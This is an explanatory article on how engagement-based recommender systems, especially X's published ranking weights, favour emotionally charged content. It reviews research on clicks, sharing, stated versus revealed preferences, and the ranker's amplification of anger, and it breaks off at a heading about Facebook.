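# Why engagement-optimised and AI-generated content rewards crowd-pleasing topics over substance

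## How does a platform decide what people see, and what would count as substance?

Most of what people read, watch and hear online reaches them through a recommender system, software that picks a few items for each person from a pool far too large to browse. The feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X (Twitter until July 2023) work this way, and search engines and streaming services work similarly. The software chooses items mostly by predicting engagement, meaning the recorded actions a person takes on an item, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Producers see which of their items spread and make more like them. Critics argue that this favours crowd-pleasing material, chosen or shaped for quick mass reaction, over material with substance, which roughly means value that a reader would endorse on reflection.

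There are names for the worst of this material. Clickbait is a headline or thumbnail that attracts clicks by promising more than the item delivers. Blogspam is thin or copied posts published to attract search or link traffic and earn advertising money. AI slop is low-quality material mass-produced with generative AI, usually to collect views.

Complaints about engagement-optimised and AI-generated content tend to combine three claims that need separate evidence: that there is a lot of it, that platforms reward it, and that it displaces better work. A website can publish a million generated articles that nobody opens, and a silly video can attract a huge audience without taking viewers from a documentary.

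### From a pool of posts to a feed

X's feed is the easiest to describe in detail because the company has published much of its code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* follows one request from start to finish through the version X released in August 2026. When someone opens the app, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent ones from accounts the person follows. A retrieval model finds others among strangers' posts by matching a numerical profile of the person against numerical profiles of the posts.

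A second model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular person is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author and so on, about sixty estimates per post. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the products:

score = sum of (weight of an action × predicted probability that this person takes it)

The software then adjusts the scores. Posts from accounts the person does not follow keep 75% of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, and a third about 44%, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. The software sorts the posts, selects fifty, runs visibility checks on them and shows thirty-five. Facebook's feed begins in much the same way. According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, the system collects recent posts from a person's friends, Pages and Groups, removes those that break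 the rules, and uses thousands of signals to predict what the person will find interesting.

In the last step, the company records what people do with each post they see and trains later versions of the model on those records. If someone often replies to provocations, the model will therefore predict a higher chance that they reply to the next one. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that these data matter much more than the code. Two different algorithms trained on the same behaviour will generally act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of behaviour.

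*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes engagement-based ranking as optimising for revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. If someone engages with a post, the system treats that as a sign that they wanted to see it.

What people see depends heavily on the weight given to each kind of engagement. Suppose, for illustration, that a like has a weight of 1, a repost 2 and a reply 10, and that a careful explainer and a provocation compete for one place in somebody's feed.

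| Action | Weight | Explainer: probability | Explainer: points | Provocation: probability | Provocation: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Repost | 2 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.200 |
| Score | | | 0.080 | | 0.236 |

The provocation scores almost three times as high as the explainer, even though the person is two and a half times as likely to like the explainer. With the other weights unchanged, the provocation would still score higher if the reply weight were lowered from 10, as long as a reply counted for more than about 1.33 likes.

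Other kinds of recommendation work the same way but use different signals. A search engine starts from a query, so an item has to match what somebody typed before its popularity can help it, and a producer who wants traffic has to guess what people will search for. Music and video services often choose one next item instead of a page, and their users mostly keep playing or skip, so time spent is a more important signal. Milli and colleagues cite a report from December 2021 that TikTok's system predicted how long a person would watch a video, along with the chance of a like or a comment.

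### The weights X has published

Twitter released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023 and, by Narayanan's account, became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, relayed an early reading in which a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as 75. Twitter soon replaced these weights, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* listed a reply at 13.5 in the new set. X did not keep the public code up to date, as Social Media Today noted when the company published new code in January 2026.

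That code belonged to a different ranker. Engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote in the notes to *x-algorithm* that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and relied instead on a neural network derived from the one behind the Grok chatbot. The final score was still a weighted combination of predicted engagements, but the weights were not published until 13 August 2026. The right-hand column below uses Foreground Digital's copy of them in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). The 2023 figure for reports comes from helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

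| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 (revised list) | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Click through to a profile | 12 | 0 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The largest positive weight in the August list is 20, for copying a post's link. Quoting a post and sending it by direct message have weights of 5 each, and following the author has a weight of 4. Tapping "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, blocking the author −31.2 and muting the author −58.8. The reply weight for an original post rises from 5 to 20 when the reader and author follow each other.

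The weights multiply the predicted probability that a reader will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Many people nevertheless read them as exchange rates. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) puts the value of a copied link at forty times that of a like, and a popular claim on X held that one report cancels 468 likes. Both ratios come from the weights, but X's engineers explain in a comment beside the numbers that a weight reflects how rarely people take an action as well as how much the company values it. If a reader has a one in twenty chance of liking a post and a one in a thousand chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the copied link adds 0.02.

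With the 2023 weights, the provocation from the example scores 0.288 and the explainer 0.057, a ratio of about five to one. With the August 2026 weights, the scores are 0.118 and 0.04, about three to one. X now gives replies less weight than Twitter did, but still enough to rank the provocation ahead of the explainer.

The negative weights can reverse this ranking. If the provocation's predicted chance of a "not interested" tap is as little as 0.2 percentage points higher than the explainer's, the explainer ranks first. A provocation therefore does best with readers who will argue with it but won't tap "not interested".

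Narayanan was glad to find that the 2023 formula apparently ignored whether people paused on a tweet as they scrolled, because rewarding that would amplify "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". The 2026 list includes time spent on a post, at 0.004 per predicted second. Taken literally, that weight means twenty extra seconds of reading would add 0.08 and put the explainer ahead, but twenty seconds of staring at something awful would add the same. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against taking the weight literally, since the model may rescale its time estimates before they enter the sum.

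X keeps adjusting the weights. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. X has also built a label for posts that fish for replies, and its engineers write that predicted replies do not count towards a labelled post's score. Under the August weights, the provocation would then score 0.018, well behind the explainer. Mick could not confirm that the label already affects live rankings, because one of the switches is not in the public code.

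Outsiders cannot check much of this. *What's missing* (2026) lists what X held back in August, including the prediction model's trained values, the advertising auction and the instructions for the AI that classifies posts. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July to invite third parties to verify that the running system matches the published code. The weights are good evidence of what X sets out to reward, but what people see also depends on the predictions, which only X can compute for real users.

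### Why engagement is the yardstick

Ziv Epstein, the first author of a study of X's feed, gives a simple reason why platforms rank by engagement in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026): "Engagement is easy to measure". One person produces dozens of engagement records in a sitting without being asked for anything. The records arrive within seconds, so engineers can test two versions of a ranker against each other and soon know which drew more activity. Asking people what they thought is slower. X's code has a place for a survey question at the twelfth slot of the feed, but the question appears only sometimes.

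Platforms also have a financial reason to seek engagement. Most of their income comes from advertising, which they sell by the view or the click, and they can show more of it during a longer visit. Milli and colleagues cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which people spent more time on the platform with a ranked timeline than with a chronological one. In a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning toolkit, Twitter's engineers wrote that with the best tweets on top, people had more conversations and were more likely to come back, because they found Twitter more useful, informative and fun. Some platforms also share revenue with the people who post, which gives those people the same interest in engagement.

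However, a furious argument can keep people on the app and still be a bad place to advertise. After X's software ranks posts, it separates those it classes as safe for brands from the rest, and may reorder them so that ads appear only beside the safe ones. The commercial incentive is therefore somewhat more mixed than the scoring formula alone suggests.

### Measuring substance

Platforms have no comparable record of substance. Much of a good article's value comes later and off the platform, when a reader makes a better decision about a mortgage or a medicine, and that value varies between readers. The actions platforms do record are also ambiguous. A reply is first recorded as the same kind of event whether it is thankful or abusive. Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the Stanford study, notes that people engage with some posts because they agree with them and with others because the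 posts make them angry, and that platforms misread both as a wish for more.

Content can be both crowd-pleasing and substantial, like a funny video that explains a tax rule correctly, and a solemn tone doesn't guarantee substance. To test whether engagement and substance diverge, researchers have to choose a stand-in for substance, and three are common.

Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets, usually mixed together, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter. This method comes close to the idea of value on reflection, but it relies entirely on what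 people report, and people can sincerely want material that is false or that flatters them. The researchers' trial timeline, built from the tweets people said they valued, contained less anger and hostility but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's existing views. Epstein's group asked 715 X users about their general values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. The group has also built a browser tool that re-ranks a feed by such values, though Epstein concedes that the resulting feed could do little more than echo personal taste.

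Researchers can also judge a post by the reliability of the publisher it links to. They take a list of news sites rated by fact-checkers or journalists and give each link the rating of its site. This method scales to millions of posts and does not depend on the reader's mood. But it gives a careless article in a good newspaper the newspaper's rating, and it cannot rate the great majority of posts and videos, which link to no rated outlet. Some studies use a cruder measure, the type of outlet. Nature Asia (2026) describes an experiment on 4,965 X users that examined, among other things, how the feed treated traditional news organisations. Ranking those organisations lower reduces substance only to the extent that they are better than whatever replaces them.

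Rated quality means that a person or a model scores the item itself for accuracy, usefulness or craft. This is the most direct approach, but it depends heavily on the judge. Milli and colleagues faced this problem when labelling the emotion and political hostility in tweets, which are easier to judge than quality. They asked both readers and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Readers may misjudge an author's feelings because of their own politics or education. GPT-4 could see only the text, without the images or linked pages, and such models have biases that need not match the public's. The two sets of labels pointed the same way, which is reassuring for judgments of anger. Usefulness is harder to judge because it depends on the reader. A beginner may rightly rate an introduction to statistics highly, while a statistician may rightly rate it worthless.

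The three measures can also differ on a single item. Viewers may say they want more content like a comedian's sketch about landlords, while no list rates its source and it contains nothing to check for accuracy.

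## Why do emotionally charged topics get more clicks and shares?

People do not always share the stories they click on, and they are not always glad afterwards that they saw them. They click in private, usually because of a headline, but share in public, where friends and followers may judge them. There is seldom any record of whether they were glad to have seen a story unless somebody asks them. Emotion affects clicking, sharing and being glad to have seen something differently, so a finding about sharing may not hold for clicking.

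### What gets the click

The best evidence on clicking comes from Upworthy, a website that became famous for clickbait in the early 2010s. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed each version to a random group of visitors and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, run between January 2013 and April 2015 and covering about 54,000 headlines and 205 million views. Because each experiment kept the story the same, the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from the appeal of the subject.

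The study used a standard word list to count positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would add about three clicks per 10,000 views. Other differences between headlines mattered much more. In one test, four headlines for the same story about marijuana had click rates between 0.58% and 0.94%.

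Robertson and colleagues predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would all attract clicks, but only sad words did. Fearful words slightly reduced clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. Moral words also reduced clicks, by more than a comparable increase in negative words raised them. The researchers suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing shows others who they are and which side they are on.

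All of this comes from one site, Upworthy, which marketed itself as a source of positive news. Its click rates also fell over the period, perhaps because readers got used to its style.

### What gets passed on

Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, studied email sharing of 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. A fifth of them reached the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Human raters scored a random 2,566 of the articles for how much anger, awe, anxiety or sadness they evoked, and for how useful, interesting and surprising they were. The researchers then estimated how each quality changed an article's chance of making the list, allowing for its length, its author's fame and the time it spent in prominent positions.

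Berger and Milkman found that New York Times articles evoking one standard deviation more anger than average were 34% more likely to make the paper's most-emailed list. Spending 2.9 more hours as the lead story had the same effect. Awe raised the chance by 30% and anxiety by 21%, while sadness lowered it. They attribute this pattern to arousal, or how strongly an emotion stirs people to act. Anger is unpleasant and awe is pleasant, but both stir people to act, whereas sadness tends to make them passive.

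Small experiments tested the explanation that people share stories more when they feel fired up. In one, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. Those who read a version called "United Smashes Guitars", in which the baggage handlers seemed not to care and the airline would not pay, rated their likelihood of sharing it at 5.71 out of 7. Those who read a milder version, in which the airline offered to help with the cost, rated theirs at 3.37. In another experiment, people were keener to share a story about a pork sausage company when its new spokesman was a rabbi than when he was a farmer. In both cases, readers' ratings of how fired up they felt statistically accounted for the difference. The experiments measured only what people said they would do, but they varied the emotion directly, which the newspaper study could not do.

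In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words, such as "hate", that appeared on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each of these words in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets. For gun control and climate change, the association was stronger among people who shared the tweeter's politics than among opponents.

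Critics doubted that counting words in huge datasets could support this conclusion. MindBlog's *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2022) quotes a parody test by Burton and colleagues, who counted the letters X, Y and Z in tweets instead. In four of their six datasets, tweets with more of these letters got more retweets. One possible reason is that longer tweets contain more of every letter and every kind of word.

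Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a replication on 849,266 tweets, using a method registered in advance. They found a 15% increase in retweets per moral-emotional word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12%, with a plausible range from 6% to 19%. The effect has therefore held up at a little over half its original size, though the estimate still depends on how researchers detect moral language. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a project still in progress, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) re-analysed nine datasets from the earlier dispute with a language model in place of word lists. Moral language in general went with more retweets in seven of the nine. For tweets about #MeToo, it went with fewer retweets when detected by the word list, but almost twice as many when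 detected by the language model.

Mentioning political opponents has the largest effect. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. They counted references to the author's political opponents, such as "leftist" in a conservative post or a Republican senator's name in a liberal one. Each such reference was associated with about 67% more shares, compared with 14% for a negative word and 10% for a moral-emotional one. References to the author's own side made no clear difference.

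The study's title attributes this to animosity, but the word counts cannot separate hostility from news. One of the most shared posts, with 82,886 shares, was a liberal outlet's announcement that President Trump had been impeached. The post counts as out-group language because it names Trump, but people would probably have shared that news however neutral the report. Hostility still seems to be part of the explanation, since "angry" reactions on Facebook more than doubled with each out-group word.

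### Which emotion wins

Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The Psychology of Virality*, reviewed this research and placed studies on two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to stirring. Most studies found that unpleasant, stirring material spreads best, and none found that calm, pleasant material does. Social media did not create this preference, since it also appears in offline gossip, which is often negative and about other people's moral failings. Rathje and Van Bavel suggest that people evolved to notice threats because missing one could be fatal, and that this tendency serves them badly when they see news of distant threats on their phones all day.

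But anger does not always get the most clicks and shares. The *New York Times* and Upworthy figures below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in the emotion, and the retweet figures come from the 2017 Twitter study.

| | Emailing *New York Times* articles | Retweeting on political topics | Clicking Upworthy headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +34% | More on climate change, less on same-sex marriage | No clear effect |
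| Sadness | −16% | −27% on average | +0.7% |
| Positive words | +13% | +92% per moral-emotional word on same-sex marriage, no clear effect on climate change | −0.8% |

Sad words attract a few more clicks on Upworthy, but sad material gets fewer emails and retweets. Positive wording reduces clicks on Upworthy headlines, though it helps *New York Times* articles get emailed. On Twitter, the effect of negative words also depends on the mood of the topic. In the tweets Brady and colleagues collected about same-sex marriage, most of the discussion was celebratory, and each negative moral-emotional word reduced retweets by 13%. In their climate change tweets, which were mostly warnings, each such word increased retweets by 31%.

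Outside politics, positive material often does better than negative material. Rathje and Van Bavel's examples include advertisements, science findings and tweets about archaeology. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*, a study of tweets that mentioned research on the virus, found 7.5% more retweets for each positive word and no clear effect for negative words.

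Which emotions spread best also depends on the country and circumstances. Posts that stir strong negative feelings tend to be more contagious in the United States, while those that stir strong positive feelings tend to be more contagious in Japan. In Spain, affection for one's own party spreads better on Twitter than hatred of the other side. In Ukraine, hostility to the out-group was a strong predictor of sharing before Russia's invasion, but afterwards solidarity with fellow Ukrainians became the strongest. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* found a similar pull towards solidarity in 62,118 posts by American politicians, commentators and partisan media.

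A producer chasing shares would therefore do well to stir people up in whatever way suits the audience and subject, which could mean outrage about a party leader, awe at a telescope picture or delight at a wedding. Anger probably dominates popular accounts of virality because much of the research covers American politics in English, where anger does unusually well.

### Widely shared but not widely liked

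Rathje and Van Bavel describe a survey in which researchers asked a representative sample of 511 Americans which kinds of content go viral and which should. People knew that divisive and negative content spreads, but most, across the political spectrum, said they would prefer positive, accurate and nuanced content to spread instead. Rathje and Van Bavel use the term "paradox of virality" for the finding that widely shared content is often not widely liked.

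One explanation is that a small minority do most of the sharing. By one estimate cited in the review, about 0.1% of Twitter users shared about 80% of the misinformation on the site. People who often interact with politicians on Twitter approve of divisive posts, but most people don't. So a post can get many likes and still annoy most of those who see it. One study found that hostile tweets got more total likes but fewer likes per retweet, and that human judges tended to disapprove of tweets with few likes per retweet.

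People may also share things they would not enjoy reading, because sharing them earns approval. And they may look at something because it is hard to look away, as drivers do when passing a car crash.

The survey may not show what people want for themselves, because someone can think accurate news should go viral for the good of the country and still prefer to watch politicians insult each other. To test for a gap between stated and revealed preferences, researchers need to measure both in the same person. Milli and colleagues came close to this by asking Twitter users about tweets chosen for their own feeds. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) measures both in young Americans, all of whom used social media for news.

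Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. Then they saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, giving more to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers judged quality mainly by how reliable the source was, using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage with them more than with posts from low-quality ones.

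In a later interview, each participant arranged fifteen posts into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as a 24-year-old activist. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did.

The study vividly illustrates the gap between what people engage with and what they choose on reflection, but it can't show how common that gap is. The final sample had only twenty people, and the researchers had excluded four others because they showed no gap. The definition was also easy to meet, since a participant only had to engage with a low-quality post and then give that kind of content one coin or none. The instructions asked people to react instinctively to the first feed, while the coin task gave them time to think. That contrast may exaggerate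 the gap, though real feeds also encourage quick reactions. One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had once brought many similar ones.

### Two selves with one click history

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled how this gap can mislead a platform. They treat each user as having two selves, a reflective one (psychologists' System 2) that weighs what is worth doing and an impulsive one (System 1) that acts in the moment. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) generalises the model. When the platform recommends something, the reflective self decides whether to start and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. In the simplest case, the impulsive self has a fixed probability α of stopping after each step, so the average session lasts 1/α steps. The person's gain from the session does not depend on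 its length.

Suppose a video app offers someone cooking lessons 100 times and celebrity quarrels 100 times. Because they sometimes have better things to do, on reflection they choose to watch only 90 of the lessons and 30 of the quarrels. But once they start watching, they find it much harder to stop watching the quarrels.

| | Cooking lessons | Celebrity quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions started | 90 | 30 |
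| Chance of stopping after each clip (α) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average clips per session | 2 | 10 |
| Total clips watched | 180 | 300 |
| Value of a session to the person | 5 | 1 |
| Total value | 450 | 30 |

If the app measures preference by clips watched, it will offer this person more quarrels, even though the lessons are worth fifteen times as much to them. A long session might mean that the clips were valuable or that they were hard to stop watching, and its length doesn't show which. In this example, the app could do better by looking at how often the person starts a session, because that is a deliberate choice.

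Real clicks are a noisier signal. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that the signals platforms collect, especially in large volumes, mostly record fast, emotional reactions. If so, people do much of their clicking, as well as their watching, on impulse, and counting the sessions they start would also mislead the app. The app would need evidence from outside the session, such as whether the person thinks a week later that the time was well spent.

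A patient user could try to teach the app to make better recommendations by skipping quarrels. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* analyses how much foresight this takes. The user has to give up some enjoyment and resist their impulses until the app has learned and its recommendations improve.

### Is popularity just preference?

Defenders of engagement can reply that this criticism is snobbery backed by statistics. People give up other activities to spend hours on these apps, which is evidence of what they want. Survey answers are weaker evidence because they take little effort and let people sound better than they are. For this reason, many economists trust what people choose, their "revealed preferences", more than what they say. Facebook has also argued that its ranking shows people what they "want to see". On this view, "substance" is just what critics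 and journalists like, and a list of reliable news sites only reflects their taste.

Popular material can be useful. In the *New York Times* study, articles that raters found practically useful were 30% more likely to make the most e-mailed list, the same increase as for articles that inspired awe, and longer articles did better than short ones. People also tend to choose subjects they care about. In an experiment with a Reddit-style page, *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that participants' odds of choosing a post were 40% higher when its topic interested them, and that they rated posts on their favourite topics as slightly better.

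The charge of snobbery works best against source ratings, which depend on professional judgement, and less well against stated preference, where the people complaining about the feed are the ones who use it. Kim and colleagues' participants also put trustworthiness and a range of views first in their ideal feeds, but balanced them against posts that the invented person would find relevant and fun.

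Behaviour can also be a poor guide to what people want when a product is hard to give up. Rathje and Van Bavel note that 70% of smokers say they would like to quit, and few people would think smokers are lying because they keep buying cigarettes. They also cite experiments suggesting that a substantial part of social media use comes from failures of self-control. Share counts can mislead in another way, because even if each share reflects what the sharer wanted, the total mostly reflects the wishes of the few people who share a lot.

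In a series of large field experiments that Rathje and Van Bavel describe, people unfollowed hyperpartisan influencers. They came to feel less hostile towards the other party and better about their feeds, and their engagement did not fall. This suggests that they had not really wanted the divisive posts. The evidence is stronger than a survey answer because the participants were judging feeds they had used. The results also suggest that a platform could sometimes remove material people dislike without losing their attention.

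However, the experiments cover only partisan politics, so they aren't evidence that people would feel better after unfollowing accounts that post dancing dogs or celebrity weddings. The defenders may well be right that people watch light entertainment because they like it.

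## Does the ranking add to this, or only pass on what people choose?

People gossiped and got angry long before software ranked anything, so a feed full of angry posts may only reflect its owner's choices. Someone who follows fifty angry commentators will see a lot of anger in whatever order the posts arrive. Milli and colleagues point out that, in later studies, people often reached extreme YouTube channels through outside links and their own subscriptions, whereas critics had blamed YouTube's recommendations. To tell whether a ranker adds anything, researchers need to know what the same person would have seen without it.

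### Two feeds for one person

X users can switch between the ranked "For you" feed and a "Following" feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. If researchers copy both of a user's feeds at about the same time, the user and the accounts they follow are the same, so any difference comes from the ranker, which reorders posts from followed accounts and adds posts from strangers. The extra exposure a post or topic gets in the ranked feed is its amplification.

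Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts in the chronological and ranked feeds of several hundred American users in 2023. Entertainment accounts had written 42.4% of the chronological posts and 51.6% of the ranked ones, so the ranker amplified entertainment by about a fifth. Political posts gained less, rising from 46.5% to 50.2%, and the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The median ranked post had 933 likes, against 40 for the median chronological post, although some of those likes probably came from earlier promotion by the ranker.

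The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline. It favours accounts that post all day, because it doesn't limit how many of their posts appear. People also discover many of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed, so past ranking has already shaped the "Following" list. And if writers have learned that angry posts reach more people, their angrier posts appear in both feeds, and comparing the feeds does not capture that part of the ranker's influence.

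The comparison also leaves open whether people wanted the difference. Someone may follow a friend for her rants and have no interest in her holiday photos, but the follow button covers both. A ranker that picks out the rants would then give that person what they would have chosen with finer controls. To test this, researchers have to ask people about individual posts. Finding out whether a feed changes anyone's opinions requires assigning people to different feeds and measuring their opinions later.

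### What Twitter's ranker added

Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users about individual tweets. They recruited participants through an online crowd-working site, and all of them used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least fifty accounts. The study's browser extension covered the screen while it copied the ranked feed, so that nobody could read the tweets early. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see more like it, how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author seemed, and how it made them feel. If they thought a tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to the other side.

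The results below are in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets in the chronological feed vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

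The ranked feed also contained more sadness (0.22) and anxiety (0.23), and its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents (0.24 each). After reading ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). They felt a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its ranker partly on whether people came back.

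The claim that the ranker gives people what they want therefore barely holds for tweets in general, and it fails for political tweets. People liked the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, even though the ranker made people spend more time on the site in Twitter's own experiments. For political tweets, they preferred the ones they would have seen without the ranker. The study offers no such evidence against the ranker's choice of sport, jokes or celebrity news.

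The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Participants also judged tweets one at a time in a survey, whereas on a real feed they could have scrolled past them. The results were similar for the first five tweets in each feed and for all ten, but another audit found that people viewed about thirty tweets in a session. One shocking tweet may also matter more than the average of the rest.

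### Ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues used the answers to build a third feed for each participant as a trial. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, hostility, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness.

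However, most of the improvement came from showing readers less of the other side. The new feed reflected what people asked for, with fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own party. Attacks on the opposing party, which they were content to keep reading, were about as common as before. Compared with Twitter's feed, the new feed did not make readers feel better about their opponents by a statistically detectable amount.

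The researchers fixed much of this with a small change. When several tweets had the same score, they chose those without hostility instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced the number of hostile tweets without showing readers more from their own side. The tie-breaking rule had a lot of influence because twenty tweets with only three possible scores always produce many ties.

Nobody scrolled through the new feed, so the test cannot show whether people would have used Twitter less. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's ranker had chosen. People might welcome polite posts from opponents, but those posts may have been rare in such a small pool.

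Research on Facebook found a different result for race and religion. Milli and colleagues cite work by Agan and colleagues in which engagement-based ranking showed people more from their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. This may be because people favour their own race or religion mainly on impulse, but favour their own party on reflection too. If so, asking people what they want would reduce racial and religious bias but leave partisan bias in place.

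### Likes, reposts and angry replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that X's ranker counts objections as approval. In September and October 2024, they collected the "For you" and "Following" feeds of 715 active American users, matched to the country by ethnicity, gender and party.

Participants answered a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. The researchers trained a language model on human judgments and used it to label the values each post expressed. They then tested which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the ranked feed. X's ranker promoted posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others, being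 dependable and protecting nature.

The researchers used a rank correlation to compare these patterns with each person's own priorities. The correlation is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Match with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
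| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What the ranker amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People followed, liked and reposted material that broadly matched their values. Replies were the exception, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of participants' engagement, but Twitter's 2023 ranking weights counted one predicted reply as much as 27 predicted likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which someone replies angrily to a post, the ranker shows them more posts like it, and they reply to those too.

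Their evidence for the mismatch is stronger than their evidence for the feedback loop. The overall correlation between people's values and what the ranker amplified was −0.15, which is weak but clearly below zero. The individual engagement data covered only 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% were replies, the finding about replies rests on about 65 replies. The researchers also didn't know X's ranking weights in autumn 2024, and they didn't change anyone's replies to test whether the feed changed in response.

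Accounts for general readers have been less careful. In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers called the weight given to replies "the smoking gun", although their paper leaves testing the mechanism to future experiments. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the data on likes and reposts do not show this.

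The gap between the parties is also hard to explain. In a preregistered second study, the figure was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). X's ranker seems to have worked against Democrats' values and been roughly neutral towards Republicans'. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might more often engage with posts they dislike, and declined to speculate further. The gap could also arise without any difference in behaviour, because tradition, security and rules tend to matter more to conservatives. A ranker that promoted posts about these values to everyone would suit Republicans better even if nobody replied in anger.

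The best support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. After the study appeared, he confirmed that the ranker had once favoured replies, and that angry replies had led it to show people more ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger). He wrote that X had since given predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait about tenfold. In the August 2026 weights, though, the reply weight for people who follow each other is 15 higher, not 15 times as high. Bier gave no data for the tenfold drop, but he had seen X's internal figures, and his account of the cause matches the researchers'.

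### When Facebook gave comments and shares more weight

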